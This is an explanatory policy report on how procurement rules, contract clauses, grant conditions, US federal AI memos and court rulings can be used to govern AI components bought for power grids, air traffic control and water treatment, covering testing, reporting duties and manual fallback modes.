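# Using procurement rules to govern AI in power grids, air traffic control and water supply

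## What infrastructure operators buy, and where AI enters

Power grids, air traffic control and water supply depend on control rooms, where staff use software to monitor and adjust a physical system. Much of that software comes from outside companies, and some of it now contains artificial intelligence (AI). Governments can regulate this AI by statute, and they can also set conditions on what the operators of these systems buy. Such a condition is called a *purchasing requirement*, and it can be a line in a tender specification, a contract clause, a condition on public funding, or a rule on how an operator chooses its sellers. A buyer can use purchasing requirements to demand things that no statute requires, but only from companies that want to sell to it.

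In this report, the *operator* is the public or private body that runs the grid, the airspace or the water system and buys the AI. The people at its desks are called its staff. The *supplier* is the company that sells, develops or maintains the AI. The *AI component* is the part of the system whose output comes from a trained model. It often sits within *operational technology*, the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment, as opposed to office IT.

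AI components differ most in how their output is used. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance that the US cybersecurity agency issued with eight other agencies, defines AI as systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. Buyers can treat these three outputs as a scale. Staff decide for themselves how to respond to a forecast. A recommendation proposes a specific action, which a person accepts or rejects. Automatic control sends the output straight to a valve, pump or switch. People have less time to catch a wrong output before it affects equipment as systems move along this scale towards automatic control.

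### Balancing a grid

A grid stores little electricity, so generation has to match demand almost second by second. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) divides this work into forecasting, scheduling and dispatch. Staff estimate demand and the output of wind and solar farms, schedule enough generation to cover the difference, and then instruct individual generators to produce more or less. ERCOT, the main grid operator in Texas, does this for some 1,250 generating units and more than 27 million customers, according to its 2025 review, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*. Staff also prepare for breakdowns. At the California ISO (CAISO), which runs most of that state's grid, software uses conventional engineering calculations to update power flows every five minutes and find the next worst-case failure (Phipps, *Control center modernization is enhancing reliability*).

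Forecasting is an obvious use for AI. About a million solar installations feed the British grid, and cloud can change their output quickly. The non-profit supplier Open Climate Fix built a model for the National Energy System Operator (NESO) that uses satellite images and weather forecasts. NESO's *Solar PV Nowcasting* (2026) reports that errors of 1 gigawatt occurred on 23% of days with NESO's in-house forecast and on 5% of days with the new one. The new forecast's average errors were 38% lower. The supplier's advertised claim that its tool is "2.8 times more accurate" is also true, but it compares an early version with the model NESO used in 2021.

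It is less clear how closely the forecast is integrated into British grid operations. Open Climate Fix's *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m* (2025) describes full integration, from day-ahead scheduling to real-time control. NESO's *Energy Forecasting Strategy* (2025), a consultation draft from the same month, states that third-party forecasts are only for reference and that none feeds the control centre's systems. NESO's project report fits the draft better: the forecast appeared on a large control-room screen for over two years, and engineers consulted it daily. If NESO connected the same forecast to the software that sets reserve power, a bad figure could take effect before an engineer noticed it, so much stricter purchasing requirements would be sensible even though the product would be identical.

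CAISO has a tool one step further along the scale. Owners of power stations and lines request permission before they take equipment out of service, and staff check that the grid can spare it. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026) reports that AI agents built on language models now analyse more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night, and that human reviewers keep final authority. Khuhro, an executive at the supplier, OATI, reports the time saved but not the rate of missed problems. CAISO's *2025 Year in Review* still called the project a pilot. The reviewers' authority matters because CISA advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

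### Separating aircraft and managing flow

An air traffic controller is responsible for a block of airspace, called a sector. They follow the aircraft in it on a surveillance display and give pilots headings, heights and speeds that keep any two aircraft a minimum distance apart, horizontally or vertically. Flow managers work further ahead. They compare the number of flights due in a sector or at an airport with the number it can handle, and delay or reroute some when there are too many. Controllers can have very little time to correct a separation error. A flow error mostly causes delay, although an overloaded sector also makes separation harder.

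NAV CANADA, the air navigation service provider that runs air traffic control in Canada's airspace, uses a "digital twin", a software model of its operation, to make predictions about airspace at cruising altitude. It plans to add weather factors in the next phase. A buyer would want that limit in writing, because flow managers most need a good forecast during storms. The next step beyond prediction is recommendation. The FAA's SMART system, which PhocusWire reported was due for trial in autumn 2026, would recommend routes and departure times. OAG's *Airline AI's Real Battle Moves Below the Interface* (2026) stresses that US controllers remain responsible for separation, which means keeping aircraft a safe distance apart. European work closer to the runway is still research. CORDIS's *Enhancing final approach management with AI* describes one such project, whose partners include Spanish and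 Portuguese air navigation service providers.

### Treating and pumping water

A water treatment plant adds chemicals to raw water, including a coagulant that makes fine dirt clump together. Mixers help the clumps grow, a basin lets them settle, and filters catch much of what is left. The process shown in slides from K-water (2025), South Korea's state water corporation, also includes ozone and activated carbon. Pumps then move the treated water to tanks and customers. Staff choose the doses and decide when the pumps run. The right coagulant dose is hard to choose because it depends on the cloudiness, acidity and temperature of the incoming water, which a rainstorm can change within hours.

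South Korean plants now let AI make that decision. At K-water's Hwaseong plant, models analyse the data every one to five minutes and set valve openings, dosing rates and equipment schedules. The American Water Works Association (AWWA), whose leaders visited the plant, gives a similar account. Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System* reports automatic dosing at another plant from May 2025.

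Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a promotional case study from a body that certifies infrastructure, credits the AI system with cutting chemical use by 14% and power use by 10%, but doesn't state the baseline. It also praises the plant for adapting to suddenly cloudy water after heavy rain with no manual intervention. CISA, by contrast, advises limiting AI control of equipment without a person in the loop. K-water trains its models on one to three years of data, which may include few severe storms, so the plant could be relying on automation in the conditions its training data covers least.

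American plants have mostly stopped at recommendations. Machine learning there is meant to inform staff, not to automate operations, according to Wastewater Digest's *Operators are building trust in machine learning recommendations at wastewater plants*. In *Development and Deployment of Data-Driven Optimization Models in Full-Scale Wastewater Treatment Plants*, staff used a model's recommendations 65% of the time, for an estimated power saving of 15% to 20%. The developers have since deployed 14 more models at eight water and wastewater plants. The 65% figure doesn't show whether the unused recommendations were wrong or staff just didn't like them. Automatic control would have sent all of them to the equipment, so a buyer thinking of moving from recommendations to control should first find out why staff didn't use them.

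### How AI differs from conventional control software

In conventional control software, an engineer writes the rules, such as starting a pump when a tank falls below a set level. A buyer can ask to read each rule and test every branch. An AI component learns its behaviour from data, and often nobody can fully explain a particular output by inspecting the model. The buyer therefore has to judge the component by its results on data that resemble the operator's own system. The operator often has to supply that data, which may be poor. ERCOT describes much of its data as incomplete, inconsistent and hard to access.

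A model can also lose accuracy when the system it works on no longer resembles its training data, a problem known as drift. ERCOT expects to tune its models continuously because the grid changes, sometimes very fast. Errors can grow even if the model is as good as before. NESO expects forecast errors, measured in megawatts, to grow roughly in proportion to installed wind and solar capacity, which it expects to double by 2030. A supplier bound to a fixed error in megawatts would therefore find the target harder to meet every year.

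Updates also complicate testing. During the British solar project, the developers rebuilt their main model and cut the average error by 29%, but test results for the old version no longer described the software in use. Some products have no distinct versions to test. WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* describes a product that keeps learning while it adjusts dosing and pumping. Khuhro argues that reproducibility and validation matter too much in grid control rooms to update a model blindly in real time. A buyer has to choose between these approaches before it can write a sensible test.

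These are differences of degree, since suppliers patch ordinary software too, and CISA notes that its guidance can also apply to older statistical models and rule-based automation. In practice, an operator may buy AI without meaning to, because some industrial devices now come with AI built in. Some of those devices need an internet connection to work. CISA advises operators to negotiate contracts that require suppliers to disclose AI features in explicit detail, so it is worth asking about AI even when buying equipment such as pumps.

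### The stages of a purchase

A purchase starts with planning, when the operator decides what problem it has, whether AI is the right answer, and how far along the scale it is prepared to go. It then writes a specification of what the product must do, publishes a tender, and evaluates the offers. Open Contracting Partnership's *Your role as a procurement officer* says that purchasing staff can have the most power over the evaluation model but can only influence the requirements. Purchasing staff and engineers need to talk, because a safety feature that engineers request can lose to a lower price if nobody scores it.

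The contract makes the winning offer binding on the supplier. The product must then pass an *acceptance test* before the operator takes delivery, pays or puts it into service. For AI, this test can include *shadow operation*, in which the AI runs on live data while staff and existing systems make every decision, so that the operator can compare the AI's output with those decisions. The product then stays in operation, usually for years, until renewal, when the operator can renegotiate the terms or leave.

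The whole sequence can take years. Busan Metropolitan City plans to start building the AI infrastructure for a rebuilt water plant in the second half of 2026 and to finish in 2029. A specification that names a particular AI model would probably be out of date by then. It should last longer if it instead sets out the required results, the records to be kept and how to return to manual control.

The specification should include a test, a reporting duty and a *fallback mode*, so that bidders can design for them and price them. The fallback mode is how the service keeps running, or stops safely, when the AI component fails or staff switch it off. The contract then has to make all three requirements enforceable.

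| | In the specification | In the contract | First needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Measure, data and conditions, including rare ones | Payment depends on passing; repeat after updates | Acceptance |
| Reporting duty | Logs the product must keep | What counts as an incident, deadlines, duties of subcontractors | Shadow operation or first day of service |
| Fallback mode | Off switch under the operator's control; manual or conventional control kept ready | Who maintains the fallback, and when staff must use it | Acceptance |

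The subcontractor entry is easy to overlook. At Hwaseong, 16 small and medium-sized firms worked under a lead contractor on dosing, energy management, maintenance and video. If only the lead contractor has a duty to report, a fault that a sensor company notices may never reach the operator. A *flow-down* clause addresses this by requiring the lead contractor to pass the duty on to its subcontractors. Contract wording can also affect which tests an operator can run. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO’s AI outage management pilot* describes grid staff testing four AI agents individually before integration, which an operator can do only if the supplier gives it access to the parts.

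Adding any of this after the contract is signed is expensive. During a tender, several bidders have a reason to absorb the cost of a log or an off switch. Afterwards only one company can make the change, and it sets the price. The engineering also gets harder. A product that never recorded its inputs cannot produce them after an incident, and an operator that has removed its old controls has to buy them again before it can fall back on them. Staff may have lost the manual skills by then, a risk that CISA singles out. NESO intends to keep its existing forecasting methods running beside new ones for a period, as far as practical, to measure the improvement. Once an operator switches the old method off, it can no longer make that comparison. The extra cost will vary from contract to contract, and the case for early drafting rests more on bargaining position than on measured costs.

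An operator's bargaining position also limits what it can ask for. For an off-the-shelf product, Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* suggests comparing the supplier's standard licence with the operator's needs; a customised product gives more room to write requirements into the contract. The same guidance warns that unrealistic expectations can prolong negotiations or cause them to fail. A small water utility that asks a large software company for access to its training data may receive no bid.

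Purchasing requirements do not cover AI that operators develop themselves. ERCOT developed its own machine-learning tools to forecast battery charge and the demand of large flexible loads, and NESO is moving its forecasting software in-house so that it controls development and maintenance. Purchasing requirements can still cover the weather data and computing services that such tools use. To hold the models themselves to the same tests, the operator would have to impose them on its own staff, or a regulator would have to impose them on the operator.

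## Finding the purchasing rule that reaches a given operator

An operator can put almost any safety condition into its own contracts, but a government needs legal authority to require one. The source of that authority depends on who owns the operator, who pays for the purchase and who regulates the service. Two neighbouring water plants could run the same dosing model under quite different purchasing rules because one belongs to a city and the other to a company.

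A search for the right rule can go in this order:

1. Establish who owns the operator. If it is part of a government, procurement law and executive instructions probably bind its purchasing staff.
2. Trace the money for this particular purchase. A grant or loan can carry conditions that the operator's other purchases do not.
3. List the regulators. Some can fine an operator for buying badly, and others can stop it from passing the cost on to customers.
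4. Fill the gaps by contract, using voluntary guidance as a source of wording.

More than one rule often applies, and the contract then has to satisfy all of them.

### What each channel reaches

A government has the most control over a contract's wording when it buys directly. For US federal agencies, the purchasing rules include two memos on AI from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. The agency buying the system enforces the contract, and losing bidders can challenge an award that broke the agency's own rules. But direct purchasing only covers what the government buys for itself, and private companies own most of the US power grid.

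The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for US federal purchasing, has the same limit. It governs purchases made by contract, with money appropriated by Congress, for the federal government's use. An investor-owned utility is a private company that buys a forecasting model for its own use with its customers' money. The FAR therefore does not apply to the purchase, even if the supplier has sold the same model to a federal agency on FAR terms.

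The FAR may still apply to the utility as a seller. If it supplies power to an army base, the clauses in that contract bind it, though they mostly concern the service to the base. Congress can extend such rules beyond the contracted service. Section 889 of the 2019 defence authorisation act stops federal agencies from contracting with companies that use certain Chinese telecommunications equipment, even if they use it only in work unrelated to the contract. A similar statute for AI would make the FAR relevant to many utilities.

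Conditions on grants and loans bind whoever takes the money, public or private. The funding body enforces them by withholding payments or demanding money back. An operator that doesn't need the funding can avoid the conditions, and they become much weaker once the operator has spent the money. With AI, that may happen years before an update changes how the product behaves.

Mandatory purchasing rules can apply to operators whether they are publicly or privately owned. CIP-013, the supply-chain security standard for the North American grid, is one example, and EU utilities procurement law also covers some private companies. Regulators or courts enforce these rules, but each rule covers only the equipment and risks its drafters had in mind.

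A state utility commission has less direct control. It decides which costs an investor-owned utility may recover from customers, so it can approve a new control system on condition that the utility files test results, or refuse to let the utility charge customers for an imprudent purchase. But commissions mostly review costs, and they may overlook an inexpensive AI component in a large upgrade. Under their usual accounting rules, utilities generally earn a return on capital investment but only recover operating expenses, which can lead them to choose a system they own over a subscription, regardless of which is safer. In most states, city-owned utilities set their own rates without a commission's approval.

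| Operator type | Example | Where to look first | Who enforces | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agency | FAA | The agency's purchasing rules (the FAA has its own in place of the FAR) and the OMB memos | The agency, its auditors and losing bidders | AI that contractors use in their own work |
| Government corporation | Tennessee Valley Authority | Its founding statute and own purchasing rules; grid standards | Its board and the grid regulators | It funds its power system from sales, so rules tied to appropriated money may not apply |
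| Investor-owned utility | Pacific Gas and Electric | Grid standards, commission approval of costs, terms of any grant | Grid regulators, the state commission, the funder | Small purchases, and local lines outside the grid standards |
| Municipal utility | Los Angeles Department of Water and Power | State and city procurement law, grant and loan terms; grid standards if it runs larger power systems | City government, auditors, the funder | Usually no outside review of costs |
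| Privatised air navigation provider | NATS | Its operating licence, safety approvals and price control | The aviation regulator | Government purchasing memos do not bind it |

### When a state buys and when it regulates

Federal law can displace, or *preempt*, a US state's regulations while leaving the state free to choose what it buys. Courts therefore have to decide whether a state's purchasing requirement is really a purchasing choice or a form of regulation.

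In the early 1980s Wisconsin refused to buy from any company that had broken federal labour law three times within five years. The ban was automatic and lasted three years. It applied to Gould Inc. because of violations at divisions outside Wisconsin that the company no longer owned. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously struck down the ban in *Wisconsin Department of Industry, Labor and Human Relations v. Gould Inc* (1986). It found the scheme "tantamount to regulation" because its evident purpose was to punish breaches of a law that Congress had assigned a federal board to enforce. The court rejected Wisconsin's argument that it was only deciding how to spend its own money.

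Seven years later, in the case now known as *Boston Harbor* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with a public buyer, the Massachusetts Water Resources Authority. The water and sewage authority was under court order to clean up Boston Harbor. It expected the work to cost $6.1 billion over ten years, and the order made no allowance for delays from labour disputes. The authority required bidders to accept a labour agreement with a ten-year no-strike commitment, and an association of non-union builders sued. The Court held unanimously that the authority was acting as a private owner might. It had tailored the condition to one job, which it wanted finished quickly and cheaply.

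Both cases concern labour law, so applying them to AI takes some inference. A state water authority that withholds payment until a dosing model completes a month of shadow operation resembles the buyer in Boston. A statute barring state purchases from any company that a federal agency has fined over AI resembles Wisconsin's. A standard testing clause for every AI product a state buys is harder to classify, because it isn't tailored to one job. OnLabor's *Notable Decision Michigan Building and Trades Council v. Snyder* describes a case that gives such a clause some support. A federal appeals court upheld a Michigan law that restricted labour agreements across public construction generally, reasoning that the state was managing its own projects.

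Conditions that still apply to a product after it is sold are riskier. Alaska required buyers of its timber to process it in the state before shipping it out. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Alaska in *South-Central Timber v. Wunnicke* (1984), and four justices reasoned that a state may set terms only in the market where it trades. By analogy, a flow-down clause about parts of the operator's own system should be safer than a demand that the supplier change what it sells to everyone else.

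None of this protects a state commission that orders a private utility to put AI tests into its contracts. The state isn't buying anything, so it is acting as a regulator. It may well have the power to do that, but if federal law displaces state rules on the subject, it can't defend the order as a purchase.

### Where federal preemption stands

Wisconsin lost because a comprehensive federal labour law already existed. Congress has passed no equivalent for AI. The main federal attempts to override state AI laws have been an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's 29 November article *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). States have meanwhile kept legislating, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June.

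*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the executive order President Trump signed on December 11, 2025, and published in the Federal Register, calls for draft legislation to preempt state AI laws that conflict with administration policy. Under Section 8, the draft must leave in place lawful state rules on "State government procurement and use of AI", but this exception limits only the proposal to Congress. Section 3 creates a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, with no exception for procurement. The task force would still need a legal ground, such as a conflict with an existing federal regulation, because an executive order can't displace a state purchasing rule by itself.

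The White House followed with its legislative framework in March 2026. It would also preserve states' own AI procurement, according to Carahsoft's *AI National Policy Framework*, a summary from a company that sells technology to governments. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the framework would keep states from regulating AI development. The framework does not change the law, according to Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026).

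The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced with four colleagues in July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no action since its referral to committee. The bill would stop states and cities from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes its targets as state laws on the most advanced models, such as California's SB-53, and lists state procurement rules among the laws that would survive.

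The bill's wording is less clear than the summary. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) makes an exception for AI procurement "by State governments" but doesn't mention cities, although the ban applies to them. A developer is anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, which would include a small company selling pump-control software. The section on incident reporting covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" that a developer reports to any governmental entity. A supplier could therefore argue that a city water utility has no right to demand incident reports. The argument is probably weak, since a clause in one contract looks much more like buying than lawmaking, but naming local governments in the exception would remove the problem.

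A commission's order to an investor-owned utility would also fall outside the procurement exception, because the utility isn't a state government. Another exception lets states regulate companies that use AI, provided they place no duties on developers concerning a model's development, training, evaluation or release. It would therefore be safer for a commission to require the utility itself to test the model and report incidents. The utility could pass that work on to its supplier by contract.

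This may all change soon. The present bill lapses when this Congress ends unless it passes first, and Democrats take over the House in January. Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan's November outline would let state laws stand if they are more protective than federal law. Anyone drafting a state rule now will need to check the exceptions again in 2027.

### Limits on funding conditions

Congress can use grant conditions to get states to do things it could not order them to do. The Supreme Court set out the main tests in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), which concerned a law withholding 5% of highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. The spending must serve the general welfare. Congress must state the condition clearly enough for a state to know what it is accepting, and the condition must relate to the purpose of the money. The condition also must not require the state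 to violate the Constitution or put so much pressure on the state that it has no real choice.

The court upheld the drinking-age condition, which put less than half of one per cent of South Dakota's budget at risk. It ruled the other way in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), where states that refused to expand Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, stood to lose all their existing Medicaid money, more than 10% of an average state's budget. The court has never said where between those figures pressure becomes compulsion.

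A federal water loan that required manual control to remain available wherever the loan paid for AI dosing would easily pass these tests if the requirement were in the loan terms from the start. The executive order's plans for grants are more open to legal challenge. Section 5 tells agencies to consider making discretionary grants depend on a state not enacting or not enforcing AI laws that conflict with administration policy. An agency would need authority for that condition from the statute behind each grant, and it would have to explain how, say, a pipe-replacement grant relates to a state's AI law. A state that depends on such grants may choose not to challenge the condition in court.

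Private grant recipients have a different protection. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court distinguished conditions that define what a grant pays for from conditions that use the grant to control a recipient's speech elsewhere. Requirements for tests and logs of the funded equipment define what the grant pays for.

State grants raise the same question as *Gould*. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Brown* (2008), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on employers using state grants to promote or oppose unions, because the state was pursuing a labour policy rather than efficient purchasing. In 2002, an appeals court had been more permissive in the dispute behind the U.S. Department of Justice's *Building and Construction v. Allbaugh* brief. It accepted that the federal government could act as an owner when it set terms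 for construction it only paid for. A state grant condition is most likely to survive a legal challenge when it protects what the grant buys.

### Trade rules on technical specifications

Even when a purchasing rule lawfully applies to an operator, it does not permit every specification. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement gives foreign bidders rights in the countries that have joined it. It covers only the purchasing bodies that each member has listed, and only contracts above set values. The US lists include 37 states and the Tennessee Valley Authority but no investor-owned utilities, so an operator should check whether it is listed before studying the agreement's rules.

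Article X forbids technical specifications and compliance-checking procedures that have the purpose or effect of creating unnecessary obstacles to trade. Where appropriate, buyers must put performance and function ahead of design in their specifications, and use international standards where they exist. They may name a brand or patent only if they can't describe the need precisely otherwise, and must then add words such as "or equivalent".

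This is a second reason for AI tenders to specify results rather than a named model. A tender can require average forecast errors below a stated level on the operator's own storm days, but it can't require a particular neural network design when other methods could meet that target. Requiring a certificate that only one national laboratory issues is also risky unless the buyer accepts equivalent evidence. The agreement has exceptions for safety and human health, but a buyer relying on them has to show that the measure was necessary.

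Pilot projects can also restrict competition in a later tender. Article X bars a buyer from taking advice on a specification from a company with a commercial interest in the contract if that would preclude competition. An operator that has spent two years testing one supplier's forecast will know that product well and could easily write a tender that no other supplier can win. To reduce this risk, it can publish the pilot's test data and let all bidders run their models on them.

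### Voluntary guidance

Advice to buyers is the weakest channel. CISA's *Secure by Demand* (2025), published in January, is a guide to choosing digital products for operational technology. WaterISAC's *Secure by Demand* (2025), a notice from the water industry's security information-sharing centre, reports that the guide has 11 partner organisations, including the European Commission, and covers 12 security elements to look for. These include event logs in the standard version of a product at no extra cost, and enough control over maintenance that the operator doesn't depend entirely on the supplier.

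The guide is not binding. The accompanying fact sheet, CISA's *Priority Considerations for Operational Technology Owners and Operators When Purchasing Digital Products* (2025), covers equipment such as the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves. It only "strongly advises buyers to consider" the elements, and no agency checks whether they do. CISA's *Secure by Demand* page lists the Environmental Protection Agency and the Transportation Security Administration as contributors. Both have regulatory powers elsewhere, but their involvement doesn't oblige anyone to follow the guide. The guide is also about cybersecurity, so a product could satisfy all 12 elements and still recommend the wrong coagulant dose after heavy rain.

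Some evidence suggests that good advice and available products are not enough. GovWin IQ's *Contractor Implications of CISA’s OT Cybersecurity Guidance* describes a later CISA report on why infrastructure operators had failed to adopt secure communication methods that were increasingly on sale, for reasons including cost and complexity. The report did not measure the effect of *Secure by Demand*, but a small utility would face the same obstacles in following it.

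The guide is more useful as a source of contract wording. An operator can copy an element into its tender and contract, and a funder or commission can insist on the same text. The operator does have to make the wording testable. The parties could disagree about what "supports logging" means, so the operator could instead require the system to record every control signal and keep the records for a year, and check this before it pays.

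## Applying the US federal AI memos when the operator is a federal agency

The federal government runs some large control rooms itself. The FAA handles air traffic. The Bonneville and Western Area Power Administrations, both part of the Department of Energy (DOE), sell power from federal dams and run transmission lines. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is a government corporation with its own power stations. OMB's two AI memos bind all of them, because the memos use a statutory definition of "agency" that includes government corporations. They apply to TVA even though it pays for its AI from electricity sales.

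OMB issued both memos on 3 April 2025. M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, covers how they buy it. An official buying a control-room tool needs both and must first check that they apply.

### Is it covered AI?

M-25-21 covers almost any system that learns from data, however simple. This includes a basic statistical model that predicts tomorrow's electricity demand from past temperatures, but not a scheduling program that only follows rules written by engineers, even if it solves a very large problem. Many products use a trained model to forecast demand and a conventional program to choose which power stations to run. In those products, M-25-21 applies only to the forecasting function.

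M-25-22 is narrower because it excludes any "common commercial product" with built-in AI, such as word-processing software that suggests text. The official must consider whether the product is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial uses apart from AI. Control-room software will usually fall outside this exception because suppliers sell it to a few specialised customers.

M-25-22 also doesn't cover AI that a contractor uses incidentally, at its own option. An operator that buys wind forecasts as a service, without specifying how the supplier produces them, could end up relying on a trained model it never tested. OMB tells agencies to consider requiring bidders to disclose their use of AI, and every tender for a control room should include that requirement.

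The two memos also treat older products differently. M-25-21 covers AI already in use, while M-25-22 applies only to solicitations issued from 30 September 2025, and to older contracts when the agency exercises an option to renew or extend them after that date. An operator may therefore have to test a forecasting tool even though its contract gives it no right to the supplier's help. OMB's answer is to test the tool by sending it inputs and observing the outputs.

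### Is the use high-impact?

The main duties in M-25-21 apply only to *high-impact AI*. A use is high-impact when the AI's output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on certain interests. These include human health and safety, and "critical infrastructure or public safety".

An output can qualify even if staff also weigh other information, because the wording is "a principal basis". Human oversight doesn't remove a use from the category, so a route recommended by the FAA's SMART system could qualify even though a person has to accept it. But OMB doesn't define "principal basis", and officials could reasonably disagree about whether a forecast qualifies when staff look at it alongside two others. Records of what staff do would help, because if they accept nearly every recommendation, it is hard to argue that the AI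 is just one input among many.

OMB also lists uses that it presumes to be high-impact. The first entry begins with "Safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure or government facilities" and ends with "traffic control systems and other systems controlling physical transit". Other entries cover industrial equipment whose movements could seriously injure people, and the use of hazardous chemicals. An AI component that sets chlorine doses at a federally run water plant could fall under the chemicals entry.

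An official who thinks a listed use is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer, and the agency must publish a summary. Unlisted uses can also be high-impact, and these are easier to miss. OMB tells agencies to decide by the definition, which covers any significant effect on critical infrastructure, while the list's infrastructure entry covers only safety-critical functions. For example, a tool that schedules power generation a day ahead may not be on the list but could still be high-impact.

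### Minimum practices, waivers and pilots

Agencies must apply seven minimum practices to every high-impact use. OMB wrote them for the whole government, so some suit a control room better than others. The right-hand column of this table gives illustrations, not OMB's wording.

| Minimum practice | What it could mean in a control room |
|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Run the tool on past storms and equipment failures |
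| AI impact assessment | Record its purpose, data, costs and possible harms; have an uninvolved colleague review it and a named official accept the risk |
| Ongoing monitoring | Track errors as the grid, the traffic or the raw water changes |
| Staff training and assessment | Practise spotting wrong outputs as well as using the screen |
| Human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable | Let staff reject an output and return to conventional control |
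| Human review and appeals for people affected | Rarely relevant to a forecast, but possibly to a tool that ranks which customers lose power first |
| Feedback from users and the public | Give shift staff a simple way to report a bad recommendation |

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they had put these practices in place. If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency must "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality", which assumes it has a working fallback mode.

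The Chief AI Officer can waive a practice for a specific AI application only if the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate this decision, and must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The agency must also publish a summary.

A grid operator could easily argue the second ground. Withdrawing a tool is more disruptive the more the operator's staff depend on it, so poor preparation strengthens the case for a waiver. At each annual recertification, the Chief AI Officer can ask what the operator has done over the past year to restore an alternative.

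Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer certifies them, but the agency must still apply the practices where practicable. OMB sets no maximum size or length for a pilot. A federal operator that wants to call something as large as CAISO's outage project a pilot should set an end date in the contract.

A tool in pure shadow operation probably needs no exemption, since nobody acts on its output. The exemption matters once staff start to rely on the tool.

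### From the solicitation to the contract

M-25-22 sets out duties for each stage of the purchase. While defining its requirements, the agency must identify the product's foreseeable uses and decide, as far as practicable, whether any is likely to be high-impact. It must disclose that decision in the solicitation when practicable. It must also tell bidders what documentation a high-impact use will require, such as the information needed to complete the impact assessment.

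Before awarding a contract, agencies must test proposed products "to the greatest extent practicable". OMB suggests they consider a test environment on their own networks. For operational technology, that environment would need to be a copy isolated from the live controls, so that an untested product can't reach a valve or a breaker.

The contract must let the agency monitor and evaluate the product regularly. OMB gives quarterly or twice-yearly checks as examples. These intervals are long for a tool whose errors depend on the weather, since a quarterly check might not reveal a winter problem until spring. An operator can ask for monthly error reports and do the fuller evaluation each quarter.

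For its own independent evaluations, the agency must use data that it has defined. The data should resemble what the product will process in service, and the supplier should not have access to it. Otherwise the supplier could tune its model to score well on the test even if it forecasts poorly in service. Secrecy is difficult for grid operators, though, because many publish their demand and generation figures, so a bidder may already have trained its model on last winter's figures.

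One solution is to have bidders submit a fixed version of their model, then score it on the days that follow. Another is to give all bidders the older part of the operator's unpublished data and withhold recent storms for scoring. This also reduces the advantage of a company that ran an earlier pilot. Neither method determines how many storms or failures a test needs.

Suppliers must give the agency the access and time it needs for an independent evaluation. The agency can let the supplier run the tests, but must monitor the testing closely and, if practicable, obtain results detailed enough for someone else to reproduce. The contract can't stop the agency from sharing results internally. This protection doesn't cover sharing them with outsiders, so if Bonneville wanted to warn a neighbouring city utility about a poor forecast, it would have to negotiate that right.

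The terms on updates are weaker. OMB only encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before deployment, or that the supplier return to the old version if the new one fails. Agencies need only consider asking for notice of new AI features. M-25-22 also sets no deadline for reporting incidents. A control-room contract needs binding terms on all of these, so the official drafting it will have to add them.

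### What changed from 2024

The 2025 memos replaced two from the Biden administration, M-24-10 on using AI and M-24-18 on buying it. OMB's *M-24-18* (2024) tied its purchasing practices to two categories in M-24-10, rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI. The new memos merge these into high-impact AI. They keep most of the older structure, including impact assessments, testing, monitoring, human oversight and waivers. M-24-10's list of presumed safety-impacting uses included AI that significantly influenced safety-critical functions of electrical grids and water systems. The current list refers to critical infrastructure in general and requires the AI to be a principal basis for the decision. An advisory forecast therefore fit the 2024 list more easily than it fits the current one.

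In December 2025, OMB issued another memo, M-26-04, on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. It carries out a presidential order that agencies buy only LLMs that follow "unbiased AI principles", which concern truthfulness and ideological neutrality. These principles have little bearing on a forecast of river flow, but the memo would matter if a federal operator bought an LLM to draft outage reports.

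### GSA's clause for language models

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts from which other agencies can order. Its clause 552.239-7001 took effect on 19 October 2026. The law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* says GSA planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule, its catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts, on 6 November. The clause will therefore apply when a federal operator orders an LLM through GSA. A tender that Bonneville or TVA runs under its own purchasing rules doesn't have to include it.

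The clause is more specific than the memos about what a supplier must do:

- **Violations.** The supplier must notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause.
- **Degradation.** It has seven calendar days to report a material change that makes outputs less accurate or truthful, increases bias or weakens safeguards.
- **Suspension.** The government can suspend use of the LLM at any time.
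- **Decommissioning.** If the government terminates an order because of the supplier's failings, the supplier's liability for decommissioning costs stops at 25% of that order.
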